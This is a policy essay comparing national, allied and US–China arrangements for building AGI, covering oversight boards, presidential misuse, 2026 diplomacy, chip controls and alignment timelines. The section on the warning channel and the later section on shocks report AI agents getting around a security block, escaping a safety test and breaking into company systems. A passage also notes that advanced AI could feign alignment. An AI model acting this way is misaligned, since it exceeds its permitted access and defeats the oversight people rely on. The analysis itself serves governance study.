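Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to block dangerous steps. Staff would have to convince the board that the system was safe before training began, after the main training run, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. Each step would need a supermajority of the board. Any technician could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. Auditors would check whether the project followed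 its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk at every stage.

These measures mostly guard against accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of the proposal. It is therefore worth asking how they would fare against a president who wanted to misuse the AGI:

| Safeguard | What a determined president could do |
|---|---|
| Board with powers from Congress | Dismiss members, leave seats empty or ignore the vote |
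| Auditors and an inspector general | Dismiss them or deny them access |
| Technicians who can halt training | Replace them, eventually with AI |
| Channels for dissent and whistleblowing | Classify the evidence and prosecute leaks |
| Limits on automated research | Declare an emergency and suspend them |
| Plan for a coup by project staff | Use it against staff who resist |

Whether the board could check the president would depend on how its seats are filled and its votes are counted. One of its models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. With all five seats filled, a two-thirds majority takes four votes, so the president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. If the president left two seats empty and the law counted only sitting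 members, three loyal members could approve anything.

Presidents can also remove officials whom the law is supposed to protect. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law required. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful, but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the models for the board.

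Safeguards are most likely to survive if someone outside the president's control physically holds them. Foreign partners might hold keys that the machines need to keep running, or competing companies might have AI that is nearly as good. Congress can cut off funding, although this threat weakens once the AGI earns its own money. Developers could train the AGI to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever holds the weights could retrain it to obey them.

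Ordinary legal checks still have force before AGI, because a president needs researchers, soldiers and legislators. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board limit how much AI could speed up the project's own research, because a thirtyfold speed-up might need thirty times as many hours of human review. This limit would also slow a power grab by keeping people in the project who could refuse to take part.

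### What could bring each arrangement to an end?

An arrangement that avoids abuse can still collapse. The ratings below are rough judgements of how exposed three versions are to five dangers.

| Danger | One state | Allied coalition | US–China project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system | High | High | High |
| A change of government | High | Medium | Medium |
| A member's exit | None | Medium | High |
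| A late rival | High | Medium | Low |
| A dispute over spoils | Low | Medium | High |

A misaligned superintelligence would end any of these arrangements. MacAskill and Hadshar think that a project's design affects the risk of autocracy more than the risk of misalignment. A US–China project might be slightly better at avoiding misalignment, because each side's auditors would have a strong reason to look for faults in the other's work. The danger is greatest when the first systems more capable than people arrive, and should fall if the project gets through that period.

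The risk of abuse recurs with every new leader. If each has an independent 20% chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that at least one of five successive leaders will want it is 67%. In a coalition where the risk is 0.2% each time, the risk over five changes of leadership is about 1%. It rises to about 23% if there is also a 5% chance each time that all the members turn authoritarian together. A dictator who had already taken over could make the arrangement more stable, though much worse, by abolishing elections, which would remove the risk from new leaders.

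A member is most likely to leave a joint project shortly before it succeeds. By then the member knows enough to continue alone, and the remaining partners do not yet have an AGI to stop it. If the United States left an allied coalition, it would take half the machines. If either superpower left a US–China project, the two countries would start racing again with nearly the same knowledge. A single state has no partners to lose, but the countries that supply its chips could stop cooperating.

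Every version could face late rivals, because the compute needed to build AGI keeps falling. The versions differ in how many capable outsiders would have a motive to try. An American monopoly would give almost every other major power a motive, while an allied coalition would mainly motivate China and Russia. If the US and China built AGI together, few states with the resources to succeed would have a motive to build their own.

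Disputes over how to divide the gains could grow as AGI changed the world. MacAskill and Hadshar think populations may be able to grow very quickly, through digital minds or artificial wombs. If a project gave each person one vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take control. If it gave each country one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

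They therefore suggest giving countries fixed shares of the vote that roughly reflect their size, but admit that these could become very unfair. If one member's digital population doubled every year, it would have about 1,000 times as many people after ten years but the same share of the vote. As a reader of the note points out, fixed shares also wouldn't stop the faction that multiplied fastest within a democratic member from winning control of that member and its votes.

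### Lasting is not the same as good

Dictatorships often end because the ruler dies, the army changes sides or the government runs out of money. AGI could weaken all three causes. A ruler could leave instructions for AI systems to enforce after his or her death, could replace soldiers with machines, and could depend much less on taxpayers. Such a regime might last longer than any democratic coalition, so durability alone is a poor goal.

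Well-meaning founders could also lock in a mistake. The people who wrote the first AGI's constitution would be deciding for future generations, and perhaps for digital minds, none of whom could vote. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that anyone can design a good world government in advance. They want the project to begin under interim terms that its members must renegotiate by a fixed date. By then, the members would have had more time to think and would have AGI to help them.

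According to Forethought, the United States got quick and favourable terms for Intelsat in 1964 in return for promising to negotiate new ones. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements, based on a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, took effect in February 1973. The United States gave up its voting majority, and its company COMSAT lost the management of the system, although the handover took until 1979.

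Forethought's draft treaty for AGI would require final terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members took four years to settle theirs. At that pace, the AGI project's members would have to start talks within a year of building AGI, and four years of talks might still be slow compared with an intelligence explosion. Another proposal in Forethought's series would start talks earlier. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short for this unless governments have prepared drafts in advance.

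A deadline is also weak if the old terms continue when talks fail. A leader with 52% of the votes gains nothing by agreeing to 40% unless it still needs the others. The United States needed partners for its satellites because they had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, but after AGI it might not need partners.

The members could instead agree that the project's permission to run expires on the deadline unless two-thirds of them renew it, and build that date into the locks on the machines. Every member, including the leader, would then lose something if the talks failed. But a shutdown could leave the project unable to stop a rival, and the leader could use that danger to demand an extension on the old terms.

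Interim terms also have to bar the project from taking irreversible steps before its members agree on final terms. If it has already disarmed other countries, claimed resources in space or given its AGI values that nobody can change, a new vote will not undo this.

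## What stands in the way politically?

In December 2026 no major government was pursuing either route. The United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The US government had also gained new power over American developers, but had not chosen one to build AGI. Each route would require much more, as the table shows for an American monopoly and a US–China project.

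| Who | An American monopoly | A US–China project |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Pick one developer, close the others and stop China | Share the chips and weights it now keeps from China |
| American AI companies | All but one leave the frontier | All hand over their frontier work or become contractors |
| Chinese government | Live with American control of the only AGI | End its own projects and let in inspectors |
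| Chip-making allies | Refuse Chinese customers for good | Supply a project they might not help to govern |

### What the United States and China agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI for several years, with few results. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster CCTV, recounts the history. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on talks in 2023, and officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.

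Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, give nearly identical accounts of the outcome on AI. The two countries would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

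Washington calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and on 29 September he ordered the US government to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence. The Chinese list uses "AI".

China and the US had already held a first exchange that month as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

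It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn. The talks were still pending on 17 November. On 24 November a photo caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, described them as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting since.

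Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering only major military operations. An AI that launched a small strike by itself would break the first version but not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military AI.

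### Would the warning channel work?

Bessent told an American audience in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

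A recent incident shows how slow such warnings could be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got around a security block and entered a government data portal. CCTV reports that OpenAI noticed this only in August and informed Australia on 10 September. A hotline between governments would not have helped before August, because nobody knew there was anything to report. Governments would first need to require developers to look for such incidents and report them to domestic authorities.

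A government may also choose not to warn the other side, since a warning reveals what its developers can do and where they have failed. If it does try, the other side may refuse to take the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### How far is this from shared development?

Before the two countries could move from exchanging views and warnings to sharing chips, weights and decisions, they would have to agree on what counts as a serious risk, what developers must do before releasing a model, how inspectors could check this, and what limits apply to training. Yuyuan Tantian suggests beginning with shared grades of risk, and with rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss developers' duties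 before release. Neither government has publicly proposed inspections or limits on training, let alone a joint laboratory.

American chip policy is moving away from cooperation with China. The rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The best Nvidia chip China can buy is the H200, and only under licence. A joint project would have to give Chinese scientists a share in the computing power that Washington is trying to keep from them.

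Mistrust is strong on both sides. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the May summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. Bessent says hackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American labs to keep their lead. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

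Some supporters of the talks value them partly as a way to learn about a rival. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably guess this, which gives them a reason to say little. New chip controls can also make American offers of cooperation look insincere to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that those controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington politics would test the relationship.

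The consultant George Chen told Ng that progress on farm trade, where agreement is easier than on AI or chips, could build trust. This is plausible, but farm trade carries little risk for either side, so a government can keep its promises on it for years and still have a strong reason to break one on AGI.

The US government also objects to international control of AI in principle. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," Kratsios wrote after the September summit, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection is an obstacle even to a joint project among allies, since real shared control would give an international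 body some authority over American AI.

An agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who made it. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a joint project might take longer than that to negotiate and build.

### How much control does Washington have over its developers?

The US government has moved faster at home. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions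 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. According to The Information, in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The Pentagon has meanwhile designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted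 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive was at the White House. CCTV reports that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on responsible frontier development.

These steps give Washington ways to inspect, delay and punish developers. In principle, a government that can delay any release could hold back every company but one. So far, Washington has used its strongest powers against a leading developer, but it has not made any other the national builder. The 19 days without Anthropic's best models probably helped OpenAI and Google, but did not shut down any rival project. The framework also concerns models that companies are about to release, so it might never apply to a company that built AGI and used it only for its own research.

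### Why has no national champion emerged?

Antitrust law is one obstacle. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of the leading AI labs would be an obvious example. The government can sometimes protect companies that cooperate from antitrust liability, as it did in 2020 when it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But that coordination was temporary, and the companies stayed separate. A permanent monopoly would be much safer in court if Congress wrote it into law, as it did for the satellite company COMSAT in 1962.

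The president would also have trouble taking over a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Even when a seizure is lawful, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation.

Investors are divided because they have backed different companies. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, and Google also has its own models. Suppose five companies are worth 1 each, and the one the government chooses will be worth 4 because the others must close. A company with probability *p* of being chosen has an expected value of 4*p*, so it gains only if *p* is above 25%. At most three of the five can have a chance above 25%. After the choice, all four losers have a reason to fight it.

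Compensation would make the choice easier to accept. If each loser received 0.8, a company would expect to gain if 4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) were greater than 1, which is true when *p* is just over 6% or higher. All five could then support the plan in advance. But the government would have to pay the four losers a total of 3.2, more than three times what a leading AI company was worth before the choice, and Congress would have to approve the money.

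Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so the new Congress is unlikely to be as generous to Trump. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though Trump would still have to sign it. A Democratic majority has little reason to put the only AGI project under a Republican president, and Trump would gain little by signing a law that removes it from his control.

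Congress is more willing to act against China. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill. These would support the single-actor route by hindering foreign rivals, but they would make the joint route harder. Since 2011 Congress has also barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance. A formal treaty on a joint AGI project would need a two-thirds Senate vote, and so in practice support from both parties.

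### What does China want?

China is publicly more favourable to international rules. It called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Yuyuan Tantian wants China to participate fully in discussions of AI and more countries to have a say. Washington accepts talks between the two governments but rejects the kind of institution Beijing wants to host.

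These positions fit each country's interests. Rules that slow everyone down hurt the leader more than the follower, and strict reporting duties would currently reveal more about American AI, because the strongest models are American. A global organisation would also give China allies among countries that resent American control of chips. China's concern about safety can still be sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CCTV that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted it, and that likewise no country wants AI to take over. But this common interest covers only the danger of losing control, so it gives the American and Chinese governments no reason to trust each other with an AGI that can be controlled.

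China's handling of chips suggests that it highly values independence. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, which he considers many years behind. He has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, but if he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to avoid relying on the United States later. Such a government would be wary of a joint project that ran on American chips, and warier still of an American monopoly. It might be more interested if the project also used Chinese machines, or if China's own chips had caught up enough for it to leave the project.

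China has not chosen a single developer either. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.AI and others build leading models. The Chinese government could merge them more easily than Washington could merge American companies, because no independent court or opposition party could block it. But their rivalry has helped them catch up, so a merger would risk slowing their progress.

### The allies that make the chips

The countries in the chip supply chain have more influence than their size suggests, but their ties to the United States and China limit how freely they can use it. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 under American pressure, yet the Dutch company ASML still made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China. The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China and need American permission to send equipment there.

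China can also retaliate, as it did against the Netherlands in 2025. In September the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, because it feared the company would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. If a threat to the supply of cheap car chips was enough to make the Dutch government back down, it would need strong American guarantees to ban sales of ASML's best machines indefinitely.

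Taiwan has the most at stake because it relies on American protection against China. Xinhua reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", as earlier presidents had also said. Even so, Taiwan could reasonably fear that a US–China project would make the United States less willing to defend it, and Taiwan would have no vote in the negotiations. An allied coalition would suit Taiwan better, and probably Japan and South Korea too, as long as China did not respond with a blockade.

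### Could a shock change the politics?

Many people who think an agreement is out of reach today hope that a serious accident will change this. Some famous shocks did lead to agreements, and others sped up a race:

| Shock | What followed | Time taken | What did states give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | US decision to develop the hydrogen bomb | 5 months | Nothing |
| Sputnik satellite, October 1957 | NASA and a faster US missile programme | Under a year | Nothing |
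| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Washington–Moscow hotline | 8 months | Nothing |
| The same crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 10 months | All but underground tests |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty duty to report reactor accidents | 5 months | Some secrecy |
| Covid-19, early 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Very little |

Although these well-known cases are not a representative sample, the quickest agreements mostly improved communication and left each side's capabilities alone. The AI incident channel is this kind of agreement. Even the test ban, the strongest agreement, let both superpowers continue testing underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. Their combined stockpile roughly doubled over the next two decades.

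Having a draft ready also helped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. After Chernobyl, negotiators could build on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The pandemic agreement started almost from nothing, and the United States had left the talks by the time the others finished.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence that AI accidents bring rivals together. Besides the Australian case, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety test in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. CCTV also relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. The September agreement followed these incidents, but Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold talks,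 before either incident involving OpenAI's agents. The incidents may have made the channel more urgent without being the reason for it.

Whether an AI disaster led to cooperation would depend largely on whom people blamed. If an AI escaped control and harmed both the United States and China, each would have a reason to accept limits. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, Congress would be more likely to tighten chip controls than to approve a joint laboratory. An attack by terrorists using AI might unite the two governments, much as China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave Washington and Moscow a common interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they could also respond by restricting everyone else's access to AI while continuing their own projects.

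A sudden lead is more likely to start a race than to end one, judging by the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and Sputnik in 1957. If an American company pulled far ahead, the US government would have more reason to take control of it and less reason to offer China a share. China might become more willing to accept a deal, but also to consider sabotage.

Public pressure has changed policy before, but slowly. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. In 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. AI was newly prominent in the 2026 midterm elections, although Transformer doubts that it decided many votes. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those worries could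 produce strict domestic laws without creating demand for a joint project with China.

Governments that wait for a shock may also run out of time. Suppose AGI is five years away, a serious accident has a 20% chance of happening each year, and negotiations afterwards take two years. An accident would have to happen within the first three years to leave enough time, and the chance of that is 49%. If one accident in three leads to real limits, the chance of having them before AGI is about 16%. A draft agreement that cut negotiations to six months would raise this to 21%. If talks before the accident also meant that half of all accidents led to limits, the chance would be 32%.

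## Under which conditions is each route the better choice?

The choice depends mainly on how hard AGI is to align and how soon it arrives. The size of the lead, the quality of inspections and the character of the leading government also matter.

### A map from 2024

In December 2024 Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compared three strategies for transformative AI, by which they mean AI that could replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

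- **Strategic advantage.** The United States, alone or with a few allies, takes control of its leading labs and races to a dominant position. This covers both the single-actor route and a coalition project.
- **Global moratorium.** States agree to halt or greatly slow the most advanced development.
- **Cooperative development.** Several developers keep building AI under national and international rules, and try to have defences ready before dangerous systems spread. Despite the name, this is not the joint route, because nobody merges their projects.

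Martin and colleagues grade how difficult alignment is from 1 to 10. Today's techniques are enough at levels 1–3, and experimental techniques are enough at levels 4–7. At levels 8–10, alignment requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible. The table shows roughly which strategy they favour.

| Time until transformative AI | Alignment easy (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
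| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5–20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with strict oversight, or strategic advantage | Moratorium, above all within 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If time is short, dangerous AI may spread before regulators and defenders are ready, so one dominant power looks more attractive. If nobody can align the AI, it doesn't matter who wins, and only a halt helps. Martin and colleagues also lean towards a moratorium when AI is extremely close, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

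The map assumes that the three strategies are otherwise equally attractive, so someone who expects strategic advantage to cause a war should rate that strategy lower in every cell. The map also omits a joint US–China project, which would need time for negotiations and might follow a moratorium.

Two years have passed since the end of 2024, so someone who still expects AGI in 2030 has moved from the middle row to the top row. If they think alignment is easy, the favoured strategy has changed from cooperative development to strategic advantage.

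Newer proposals also fall between the categories. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China put almost all AI chips in data centres that both can audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan mixes cooperative development with a moratorium, and it follows neither the single-actor nor the joint route because the companies stay separate.

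### What has to go right

Barnett and Scher list seven ways an American national project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. The table restates these as requirements, next to a matching list for a US–China project. The second list draws partly on Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, which sets out the conditions under which different strategies could work.

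| Stage | American project | US–China project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lead that lasts | A deal before either country thinks it can win alone |
| Spread | No dangerous AI in the hands of terrorists | The same, with two countries' staff inside |
| Rivals | No war or crippling sabotage | No secret project by a partner |
| Technology | Enough chips, and AI research that keeps paying off | The same, with gains from pooling chips |
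| Alignment | AI that stays under control despite the hurry | AI that stays under control and is not secretly loyal to one partner |
| Outcome | A decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers | Partners who stay, and outsiders who cannot catch up |
| Government | No power grab, but enough will to use the AGI | No seizure by a partner, and no deadlock |

A plan's chance of success falls quickly as the number of steps that must all succeed grows. If five steps each have an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With seven steps, it is 21%. For a seven-step plan to have an even chance, each step needs about a 91% chance of success.

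But the steps are not independent, because a competent government would do better at most of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government is competent. If it is, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step, and if not, 65%. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all five succeed rises to 44%. Success at one step can also make another less likely. Chip controls that protect the lead, for example, also give rivals a reason for sabotage. Five steps with an 80% chance each can have any combined chance from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are connected. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded, such as how likely the United States is to avoid war once it has a large lead.

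A plan can also fail without causing a catastrophe. If AI research stalls, an American project misses its goal but does no great harm. A joint project is most likely to fail at the start, when governments can't agree, which would leave the world with the race it already has. An American project might instead get through the early stages and then fail at alignment or in a war, when there may be no chance to try again.

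### The size of the lead

A large lead gives a single actor time for safety work. Parikh thinks that actor needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, unless progress compounds so fast that a small lead soon becomes a large one. Parikh sees a large lead as an obstacle to a joint project, because the leader has little reason to join and could dominate its partners if it did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race. A growing American lead would therefore make China more interested in a deal and the United States less interested. The best time for a deal is when the lead is large enough to worry China but too small for the United States to rely on. A lead of months may meet both conditions.

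In Roussel and colleagues' model, the temptation to race is greatest when two states are almost level, so a small lead could also lead to a race. Finke adds that the size of the lead affects the terms of a halt. A leader that is far ahead and mainly worried about the danger can insist that the halt last until AI is safe, even if that is harder to verify than a fixed date.

### The difficulty of alignment

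The harder alignment is, the stronger the case for the arrangement that allows the most time for safety work. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) expects 2–9 months for this work at a leading company, 1–3 years in a project backed by the US government, and about 10 years under strong international cooperation.

The table shows how likely researchers are to solve alignment in time if their chance of solving it is the same every year. The calculations use a figure from within each of Greenblatt's ranges.

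| Average time needed | Company, 6 months | US government, 2 years | International agreement, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 5 years | 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 20 years | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If alignment takes a year on average, an agreement adds about 14 percentage points to what the US government could achieve alone, but a serious risk that the agreement breaks down could cancel that gain. If alignment takes five years, the agreement adds 53 points. If it takes a century, even ten years is far too short.

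People disagree widely about which row is right. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, while Forethought's comparison of Western projects assumed a chance of doom below 10%. Martin and colleagues thought a central project could handle moderate difficulty better than regulated companies, because it could put as much effort into alignment as it wanted. Barnett and Scher doubt that a racing project would notice the problem, since advanced AI could pretend very convincingly to be aligned. They also warn that a rushed project could fail even if the problem is easy.

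Easy alignment does not clearly favor the single-actor route either, because an AGI that reliably does what it is told would also obey a dictator. The case for sharing control therefore becomes stronger as the fear of losing control of AGI fades, but rivals would then have less reason to cooperate. Finke points out that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was a danger.

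### The speed of progress

If AGI is close, a joint project may not be ready in time. The United States could start a national project using its own companies and chips, while a treaty organisation would first need members, rules and sites. Bostrom recommends open investment in AI companies especially when AGI is close, because this approach needs few new institutions.

The choice also depends on how fast AI progresses after the first AGI. Parikh thinks a coalition needs progress fast enough to keep it ahead of outsiders, but not so fast that a member with access to the model could take over the project. The range of speeds that meets both conditions may be narrow. A single actor has no partners to worry about, so fast progress mostly helps it dominate, though it also leaves less time to notice mistakes.

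Plan A objects to treating speed as fixed. Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. On this view, a short deadline is a reason to negotiate a slowdown first rather than give up on cooperation. The weakness is that the parties must agree on the slowdown before the deadline.

### The quality of verification

Better inspections mainly help the joint route, because excluded rivals would rarely allow them. They also help careful developers compete. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers lose more by breaking safety rules than by following them, caution becomes a competitive advantage. Suppose a developer gains 10 by cutting corners and inspectors catch half of all violations. The penalty must be above 20 to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors catch 90%, a penalty just above 11 is enough.

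Plan A is designed to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins at under 10% in its scenario. A reader objects that China could sign, keep a secret project and still gain, because the deal would slow the United States down. This is a good objection if slowing the United States is valuable in itself, but the deal would also slow China's open projects, so it isn't obvious that China would gain overall.

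Very good verification could also make a joint laboratory unnecessary. If inspectors can tell what is happening inside each data centre, separate companies can continue under supervision. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project prefers supervised separate companies, because no single project would build an overwhelming lead. A joint laboratory is more useful if governments can find each other's chips but can't tell from outside what the chips are doing.

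Work on verification can begin before any deal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. They were still competing in nuclear weapons at the time.

### The character of the leading government

Parikh thinks dominance makes most sense for someone who is confident that the leading power would act much more benevolently than others, or who is very worried about many actors having powerful AI. Suppose sole control by a decent government is worth 100, sole control by a despotic one is worth 0, and a compromise between rival governments is worth 70. Sole control is then better only if the leading government has more than a 70% chance of staying decent.

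That chance has to cover later leaders as well, and in the earlier example of five successive leaders it was only 33%. Supporters of an American project can answer that sharing control with an authoritarian government is worth much less than 70. If it is worth 30, the two options are nearly equal. A coalition of democracies tries to avoid this choice, but leaves China outside.

### Can a government change course?

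Martin and colleagues think it is much harder to abandon the strategic advantage route than to adopt it later. A country that negotiates first can still start a national project if talks fail. To switch to cooperation after racing, it would have to regain the trust of rivals who may already have expanded their own projects in response. Its leaders would also have to give up power they were about to gain.

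Early talks are worth more than their chance of success suggests, because a government can still go alone if they fail. Suppose that going alone immediately succeeds 20% of the time, that talks have a 10% chance of producing a joint project, and that the joint project would then work 60% of the time. The joint route alone would have a 6% chance of success. If the government tries talks first, and the delay reduces its chance of succeeding alone to 18%, its total chance is 6% + 0.9 × 18%, or about 22%, compared with 20% without talks. Talks are no longer worthwhile if the delay reduces its chance of succeeding alone to below about 15.6%, for example because a rival used the time to catch up.

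Barnett and Scher argue that a national project could make it easier to change course later, because with all American development in one place, the government would have fewer developers to stop and could turn the project's staff to building tools for verifying a halt. The government would still need warning signs that it took seriously. One such sign would be that developers still can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, since they would then probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties.

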